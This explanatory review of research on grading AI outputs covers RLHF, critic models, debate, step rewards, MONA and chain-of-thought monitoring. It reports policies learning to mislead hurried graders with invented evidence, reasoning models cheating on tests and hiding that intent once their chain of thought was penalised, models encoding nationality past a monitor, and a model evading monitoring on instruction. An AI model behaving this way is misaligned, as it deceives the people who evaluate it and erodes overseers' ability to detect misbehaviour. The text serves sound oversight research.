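| Questions, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The policies' true accuracy barely changed. In the first row, graders' final choices between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. This was not due to carelessness, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them. One of those programs passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the official tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained policy's attempt. On the questions, the trained policy invented more convincing evidence, including statistics.

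In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll attribute much of the result to major bugs in the training setup. The code cut each passage so short that the policy could not have worked out the answer in about 87% of cases, and the reward model never received the passage. The policy could therefore learn to give persuasive answers but had little chance of learning to give correct ones. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages and used a newer model, accuracy rose above 70% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human grading or retrain the programming policy.

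The original team replied that they deliberately limited the reward model's information, because a hurried grader can't check a long text either. Some grading is like that, but this does not explain why the policy could not see the text. The experiment shows that a policy trained to score well with a judge that can't check its claims can mislead people. It is weak evidence about how often this happens when the policy and the judge have the necessary information.

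### Inserting bugs to train a critic

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT with almost the same method as ChatGPT. CriticGPT received a question and an answer, usually containing code, and wrote comments attached to quoted parts of the answer. Contractors ranked these critiques the same way they ranked ChatGPT's answers.

A contractor who hasn't noticed a bug can't tell that a critique missed it, so McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert bugs themselves. In the baker's problem, a contractor would take a correct solution, change "15 bags" to "16 bags" and note that 60 ÷ 4 is 15. That contractor could then tell at once whether a critique catches the error.

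The contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers did not strictly enforce this rule, but it made the bugs noticeably subtler. Each contractor then compared their own description of the bug with three critiques written by models. They scored each critique from 1 to 7 on its overall quality and on whether it caught the inserted bug, missed any other serious problem, and included quibbles or made-up problems.

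Contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it was complete or contained quibbles. When they compared critiques of ordinary ChatGPT code and had no description of a known bug to refer to, they often disagreed about which was better. Critics trained only on such code did far worse, and the researchers suspect this disagreement was the reason. Graders of reasoning steps have the same problem, since they usually don't know in advance where the mistake is.

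In one example, ChatGPT was asked to write a function that opens files only in a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT wrote that a folder with a similar name, such as "/safedir2", would also pass this check. It also listed as a problem that the function opened files only for reading, though nobody had asked for that to change. A grader has to accept the first comment and reject the second.

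### Contractors, the model and teams

For comparison, contractors from the pool that trained ChatGPT wrote their own critiques. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and took about 50 minutes per critique. Some also worked with CriticGPT, whose comments were already in the form when they began. They often kept or deleted these comments but less often added their own.

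On bugs that an earlier contractor had found in ChatGPT's real output, other contractors made the following choices without knowing who had written each critique:

| Comparison | Share preferring the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 62.8% |
| A contractor with CriticGPT or an unaided contractor | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT or ChatGPT as critic | 62.7% |

They preferred the models' critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on the inserted bugs, which were harder for people to spot. Both models caught many more of these bugs than unaided contractors did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this first to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to gaps in their knowledge, for example of some Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs.

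Teams caught far more of the serious problems than people working alone, but no more than CriticGPT alone. They raised fewer invented bugs and quibbles than CriticGPT, though more than people alone. The contractors in the teams therefore helped mainly by deleting bad comments, which doesn't help when the model misses a bug.

### Errors in "flawless" training data

McAleese and colleagues also ran a version of CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data that a grader had already rated "flawless". Most of these answers did not involve code. Where CriticGPT reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique, and in 24% of cases decided that the critique had found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

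The 24% comes from answers that CriticGPT had already flagged, which probably contained more errors than the rest, so the gap does not mean that the critic made people four times as good at finding errors. Some contractors may also have accepted false criticisms because they sounded convincing, and nobody checked their verdicts against known correct ones. Even so, errors had clearly got past single human labels into ChatGPT's training data, and a critic could direct people to some of them.

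The study did not test whether better labels produce a better policy, because repeating ChatGPT's training with and without critiques would have cost too much. McAleese and colleagues warn that a critic might replace varied human mistakes with consistent mistakes of its own, which could make the training worse. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (June 2024) announced that the company had begun work on adding such critics to its grading. It also acknowledged that graders sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about a bug the critic had invented.

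### More errors caught, more errors invented

A critic can catch more bugs simply by making more complaints. To control this, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT generate 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose a critique that quotes two passages scores 1.0 and one that quotes five scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the totals are 1.2 and 0.9, so the short critique is selected. With a bonus of 0.3, they are 1.6 and 1.9, so the long one is selected. The researchers tried four bonuses, which gave averages of 2, 3, 4 and 5 quoted passages per critique. Larger bonuses led to critiques that covered more of the serious problems but raised more false alarms. The researchers used the bonus that averaged four passages for most results and write that they don't know which balance is best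 for training.

A later team at OpenAI built a code reviewer for people to use in their daily work, and decided that false alarms mattered more than missed bugs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, judge a comment by its expected benefit:

benefit = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose missing a real bug would waste 60 minutes later, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. The comment is then worth making if it is at least 37.5% likely to be correct. If missing the bug would waste ten hours, about 5% is enough.

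Trębacz and colleagues write that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for practical deployment. Their own reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more critical problems with fewer false alarms. Programmers changed their code after 52.7% of its comments. For automatic checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues accept some false alarms to catch more errors. That makes sense when a program reads the output, but a human grader has to investigate every alarm.

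People may stop reading alarms when there are too many. A developer interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) described being flooded with false positives and then missing real problems. Good suggestions can also slow reviews. In randomized trials at Meta, described in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), reviews took longer when reviewers saw AI-written fixes, because they felt responsible for checking them. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the fixes only to the code's authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

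### Help with questions people can't answer alone

Critiques from an early version of CriticGPT gave contractors no significant help on a harder task. McAleese and colleagues collected pairs of solutions to difficult programming-contest problems, one correct and one incorrect, and gave contractors 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. ChatGPT had needed many attempts to produce each correct solution, whereas the critic wrote only one critique per solution and usually could not find the bug.

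In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told people that a model was usually but not always right, and had them judge its answers. In the first study, 192 people talked to a version of GPT-4 that was correct on 75% of the questions. Half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading these arguments gave no overall advantage, although it helped when the model's own answer was wrong. In the second study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong.

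Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from an earlier, more encouraging study, in which people with an AI assistant did better than both unaided people and the AI alone. They may have succeeded partly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy works as long as people know things the model doesn't, and it helps less as models improve.

The form of the help also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, people and a model checked 1,918 sentences for factual errors. The model was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, a majority vote of people was right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, and showing the people the search results and quotations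 that the model had found raised it to 91.3%.

When the assistant also showed its verdict, reasoning and confidence, people relied on it too much. Evidence alone helped when the assistant was right and did not hurt when it was wrong. But this benefit disappeared as people gained experience with the task, and the more directive help then made them less accurate. A developer who employs the same graders for months could not assume that an assistant that helped them in the first week is still helping.

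This approach depends on the model being less confident when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested it on eight sets of questions, including university-level science and the detection of deception, and found a gain of only 0.4 points over the AI alone. The model was about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. On the questions where it was least confident, people alone got 28.4% right, the AI alone got 37.7%, and people got 38.3% after seeing the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. Nearly all of the reliable gain came from questions where a suggestion was right. Where the AI was wrong, the 5.3-point improvement was not statistically significant.

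Xu and colleagues also split questions into smaller ones and asked people about the ones the model was unsure of. This raised accuracy on questions about long texts by 25 points but did not improve deception detection. They suspect that the smaller questions concerned the topic of a conversation, not whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. Similarly, a grader can verify every calculation in a proof without noticing that the proof leaves out a case.

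Another proposal, called debate, has two models argue for opposite answers before a person decides. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between true and false statements about unfamiliar technology. Reading a debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy after talking to a single adviser was about 50%. The debates corrected many false beliefs, but 57.6% is still not far above chance. The comparison also puts the single adviser at a disadvantage, because it had to argue for the wrong statement half the time, whereas a critic is usually meant to be right.

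### Finding errors in proofs

An assistant can reduce an expert's work on a proof by naming a specific error, which is easier to check than the whole argument. Nie and colleagues found the same difference when a model did the checking. It gave a bad item a higher rejection score than a good one 68% of the time for whole research proofs and 90% of the time for single proposed errors. Their system, OSVerify, therefore has one model search a proof at several levels of detail and suggest errors. A second stage decides whether each one is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.

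The purpose is to give experts fewer bad proofs to read. If a share p of proofs is valid, the number that an expert reads for each valid one kept is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − share of invalid proofs rejected) / (p × share of valid proofs kept)

A simpler method than OSVerify had the model judge each research-level proof many times and rejected those with a large enough share of votes against them. With the cutoff set to keep at least 95% of the valid proofs, it rejected 35.9% of the invalid ones, compared with 58.0% for OSVerify and 62.3% for OSVerify with extra training. If 5% of proofs are valid, an expert with no filter reads 20 proofs for each valid one. With a filter that keeps 95% of the valid proofs, the expert would read about 13.8 using the simpler method, 9.4 using OSVerify, or 8.5 using OSVerify with extra training. This usefully reduces the expert's reading, but most of the remaining proofs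 are still invalid, and they are the ones that a model failed to reject.

A proof can pass several AI reviews and still be wrong. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a proof that GPT-6 Pro drafted, then repaired after OSVerify found a major error. Three further reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding agent Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof. OSVerify also found a significant mistake, later confirmed by experts, in each of eleven mathematics papers that OpenAI had released. The main conclusions still held after the papers were revised.

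Critics can also accept flawed work and reject correct work. *ProofCouncil*, a 2026 paper about an AI system for open problems, describes one critic that accepted a proof that relied on an unsupported claim, and another that rejected a different proof at every stage, although human referees found it correct apart from minor revisions. On a third problem, a critic that had followed the earlier drafts accepted incomplete versions seven times, while a fresh critic rejected all of them. A human grader who has already read the assistant's opinion may have a similar difficulty.

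### What an assistant could save on step labels

Suppose the first error in a nine-step olympiad proof is in step 5. Mathematicians needed 16 minutes per step for such proofs, so an unaided grader who stops at the error takes 80 minutes. If an assistant points to step 5, the grader might confirm the error in 16 minutes, but someone still has to check steps 1 to 4 for an earlier one. The assistant saves up to 64 minutes if the grader trusts it about those steps, but almost nothing if the grader reads them as carefully as before. When a proof is correct and the assistant reports no error, the grader still has to read all nine steps or trust the assistant.

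*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) divided the work this way. GPT-5.6 Sol named the first wrong step in 180 solutions, and a human inspector read that step and looked for earlier errors. The inspector agreed with the model in 93.9% of cases, while ProcessBench's experts were unanimous on only about half to two thirds of faulty solutions. The comparison is imperfect because the problems were different, and three people have more chances to disagree than one person and a model. The inspector also saw the model's choice before judging, so the 93.9% figure doesn't measure how often someone working alone would have chosen the same step.

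On subjective questions, crowdworkers in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) shifted their labels towards a model's suggestions. Experts might resist such suggestions better, but they don't always have time to check them. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged AI-written reviews of research papers. One thought a criticism of a paper's code was probably right but had not read all the code. For two other criticisms, the experts noted that they had checked the point with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

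A developer can measure this reliance with the method OpenAI used to train CriticGPT. Contractors insert errors into correct steps, the developer withholds the assistant's comments on some of those errors, and graders label the solutions as usual. If graders find the errors the assistant mentions but miss most of the others, they are only approving the assistant's labels. Graders could also record their own verdict before seeing the assistant's, which would show when they changed their minds. But they would then have to read every step, so the assistant would no longer save much time.

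## OpenAI's choice not to reward the chain of thought

Better tools could help graders label more reasoning steps, but some safety researchers doubt that developers should train on such labels at all. When OpenAI published PRM800K in 2023, it hoped to train models to reason in ways that people endorse, but when it released the reasoning model o1 in 2024, it decided to keep people's preferences out of the reasoning. Supporters of step rewards worry about what a model might do to get a good result, while opponents worry that a model trained to write reasoning people like will stop revealing its plans.

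### Judging the work before the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022), of the research organisation Ought, argued for step rewards in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. People often trust work before they see its result. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it. An AI system could earn trust in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, it might clarify the question, search for studies, discard the irrelevant or biased ones and summarise the rest. People could demonstrate or judge each task separately.

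Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons for working this way. First, for some tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy over decades, the outcome arrives too late to serve as a reward. Second, an outcome reward can only measure whether things seem good, and a capable enough system might find it easier to tamper with the measurement than to do the work.

They also concede that training a whole system on one measure of success nearly always improves that measure, and that in image recognition and language processing, systems trained this way have displaced more structured ones. DeepSeek-R1's success with final-answer rewards fits that pattern. Their proposal also goes further than step labels, because it divides the work among components with separate tasks, much like the stages of Thomson's legal research. The lines of a single chain of thought are harder to separate.

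Uesato and colleagues expected that people who could follow a system's reasoning would more easily notice if it was manipulating people to improve a metric. PRM-RL also rewarded each step separately. Because a step received no reward for its effect on how later steps would be judged, the policy had no incentive to tamper with later feedback.

### MONA: rewarding a forecast

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a general training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with its own reward and with the rewards that follow:

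ordinary credit = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

MONA ignores the later rewards and adds an overseer's approval instead:

MONA credit = r₁ + a₁

Here r₁ is the reward for the current action, r₂ and r₃ are rewards for later ones, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The approval, a₁, is a forecast of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next.

In one of their tasks, a model writes ten tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns one reward for valid tests and another for the share of them that the program passes. Suppose easy tests and thorough tests both score 1.0 for validity, but the program passes all the easy tests and only 60% of the thorough ones. With γ = 1, ordinary training credits the easy tests with 2.0 and the thorough ones with 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 1.0, so an overseer who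 values thoroughness can give the thorough tests the higher reward. In the experiment, ordinary training earned the higher measured reward, but the MONA models' programs did better on high-quality tests they had not seen.

Another experiment is more relevant to the dispute about reasoning text. A Gemini model rewrote invented loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected each one based only on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised references to nationality in the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the rewarded decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time.

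In five training runs with each method, the monitor penalised almost nothing (less than 0.002 on a scale up to 1). Yet the models trained the ordinary way made better decisions than was possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, these models did much worse, so the rewritten text must still have conveyed the nationality. The MONA models scored about as well as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing it did not affect their results.

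Both kinds of model had received the same rewards at each step, so step rewards alone did not prevent the problem, because ordinary training also credited the first step with the success of the final decision. It is less clear whether the monitor taught the models to conceal anything. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalizing it, and the model still did not mention nationality.

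The overseer's forecast must not depend on the actual outcome. When Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed model make the loan decision and rewarded the first step according to the result, nationality influenced the decisions again. MONA therefore rules out labels like those in *Math-Shepherd*, which rate a step by completing the solution several times. People could supply the forecasts, though the students did badly when they tried to predict models' responses from the models' reasoning. In a simple grid game, even inaccurate forecasts could lead to good behaviour, as long as training also took some later rewards into account.

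MONA does not prevent cheating within a single step. A model can still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad step is promising, much as other policies learned to convince hurried graders. MONA also gives up good plans that the overseer can't foresee, such as a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled top players until after the game. Farquhar and colleagues consider the method unnecessary for current systems and intend it for much more capable ones.

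### Why OpenAI left o1's reasoning alone

In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, OpenAI says it may want to read a model's chain of thought for signs that the model is manipulating the user. This works only if the model can express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI writes that it "cannot train any policy compliance or user preferences onto the chain of thought". It also hid the raw chain of thought from users and showed them a summary instead, also citing other reasons, including competitive advantage.

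OpenAI did shape o1's reasoning in another way, by teaching the model its safety rules and how to reason about them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes training models to identify the relevant rules in their chain of thought before they answer. This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the o1 announcement. But teaching a model to consider a rule may have a different effect from penalising forbidden thoughts, because it adds to the model's reasoning rather than giving the model a reason to leave something out.

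OpenAI tested such penalties in a study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, published in March 2025. Bowen Baker had also worked on the PRM800K paper. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes how the researchers gave a reasoning model programming tasks that required it to make a set of tests pass. The model sometimes cheated, and it often wrote in its chain of thought that it was going to. GPT-4o caught far more of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions.

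The researchers then reduced the model's reward whenever the monitor flagged its chain of thought. The model cheated less and solved more tasks properly. But it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating because the chain of thought no longer revealed it.

The researchers deliberately showed the monitor only the chain of thought in this experiment, not the actions. The model would have had less room to cheat unnoticed if the monitor had seen both, so the result does not establish how often penalties would fail in a system with other checks. It still shows that once training has rewarded a clean chain of thought, a cleaner one is poor evidence of better behaviour.

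*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), with researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among its writers, explains why the chain of thought is informative. Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, which limits how many calculations a model can do in sequence before it writes the next token. For longer reasoning, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A model therefore needs the text on hard tasks, but on easier ones it may write out its reasoning only out of habit, which training could weaken.

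Korbak and colleagues write that rewarding valid steps might make a model's chain of thought less faithful, as might rewarding brevity, style or inoffensive wording. But they add that developers might decide the loss was justified if step rewards greatly improved the model's alignment and made its reasoning only slightly less informative.

### Writing for a reader and thinking in private

Supporters and opponents of rewarding reasoning steps are often talking about different texts. When a model submits a proof, the reader needs every step to be correct and clear. The model's private trial and error before the proof is most useful to a monitor if the model has not learned to make it look good. A developer could reward the steps of the proof without grading the private reasoning.

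The mathematicians' labels on olympiad proofs would suit this approach because they cover the solutions the models submitted. MONA would too, since its steps can be actions or replies instead of lines of private reasoning. OpenAI suggests a similar division for users, in which a separate model can summarise or clean up the reasoning before they see it.

This leaves the credit assignment problem unsolved for the private reasoning, because labels on a finished proof don't show which private attempts were worth making. It is also hard to train the proof without affecting the reasoning, because the same network usually writes both. Korbak and colleagues warn that rewarding answers for looking good may change the reasoning that leads to them. If graders can see the reasoning, it may influence how they rate the answer, and the reward model will learn from those ratings.

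### Correctness and appearance

PRM800K's graders judged whether reasoning steps were correct, while OpenAI's monitor looked for stated intentions to cheat. A grader can check whether 60 ÷ 4 is 16 without knowing anything about the model. But if a model stops writing that it plans to cheat, a monitor that reads only the text can't tell whether it has dropped the plan. OpenAI's experiment is therefore good evidence against penalising bad intentions, but only indirect evidence against rewarding correct steps.

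A reward for correctness can become a reward for appearance when the judge is weak. Policies earned high scores from PRMs by submitting greetings, for example. Other rewards target appearance deliberately. PRM800K's graders rejected true steps that took too long to check, and DeepSeek rewarded R1 for reasoning in one language. Such rewards could help with monitoring, which depends on understandable text. Korbak and colleagues note that training on outcomes alone may cause a model's reasoning to drift away from readable English. Leaving the text unrewarded therefore also has risks, and a mild reward for readability may do more good than harm.

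### Strong pressure, weak pressure and accidents

OpenAI advises developers against putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, though nobody has established how much pressure is safe. OpenAI's experiments suggest that light pressure can make models more capable and better aligned, but the company still urges extreme caution because developers may not notice when a model begins to hide its intentions.

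Two companies have since accidentally put some training pressure on the chain of thought. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error had exposed the chain of thought of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward function in about 8% of training episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. Opus 4 was affected too, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear whether it wanted to avoid such exposure.

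Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks checking 100 random samples would probably have revealed the 8% error. The chance that none of the 100 would be affected is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding a sample affected by the smaller error.

Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding such mistakes, but OpenAI later disclosed making one too. OpenAI had scanned past training runs with a system it built to detect training on the chain of thought, and found that some automatic graders had been able to read the reasoning. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

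OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and its measure of how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed fairly constant. It also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found that this measure was unaffected. The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly accepts OpenAI's conclusion that the damage was probably small, but points out that a weak effect can matter in a very large training run. If access to the reasoning changed the grader's verdict in 1% of the episodes it scored, that would be only 150 in every million episodes overall, and OpenAI's comparison of graders could have missed it. But if the run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, up to 1.5 billion of them would be affected.

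The reviewer estimates a roughly 3% chance that the models learned to leave out signs of dangerous goals or similar warnings. Such omissions would be hard to detect with a general measure, because the rest of the reasoning could stay as informative as before. These accidents are also limited evidence about human step labels, since the graders were models and nobody had designed them to reward good reasoning steps.

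### What OpenAI and Anthropic say about reasoning text

OpenAI's clearest recent statement is in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), where it writes that it put no direct optimisation pressure on the chains of thought of these two models, whose weights can be downloaded. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra calls preserving OpenAI's ability to monitor chains of thought a core goal of the company's research. Anthropic describes the cases where it exposed chains of thought to reward during training as errors. But Redwood Research notes that Anthropic relies little on reading the chain of thought when it argues that its models are safe, so preserving the text's usefulness was not one of Anthropic's top priorities.

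Even so, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less useful to monitors than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. In tests, it sometimes evaded monitoring when OpenAI instructed it to. The decline would make bad behaviour harder to find, but it is not evidence that Astra behaves worse, because Astra broke safety and security restrictions less often than Sol in other tests. The overview does not give a cause for the decline or specify whether any part of Astra's training rewarded the reasoning text.

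A developer can change a model's reasoning without grading it. Redwood Research mentions that OpenAI sometimes trains models on the outputs of earlier ones, so a new model may inherit reasoning that is hard to monitor. Rewarding answers can also affect the reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, mainly because they don't clearly separate thinking from answering. Training that improves their answers would then also make their reasoning tidier. If he is right, a strict ban on grading the chain of thought would remove only part of the training pressure on it.

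*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) therefore takes a different approach and trains models to make their chains of thought easier to monitor. This training also influences what the models write, but it aims to make the text informative, whether or not a reader would approve of what it reveals. In the experiments, monitoring improved both for models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor and for models without that problem. The researchers have not yet established whether the gains would survive further training or a model's attempts to evade its monitor.
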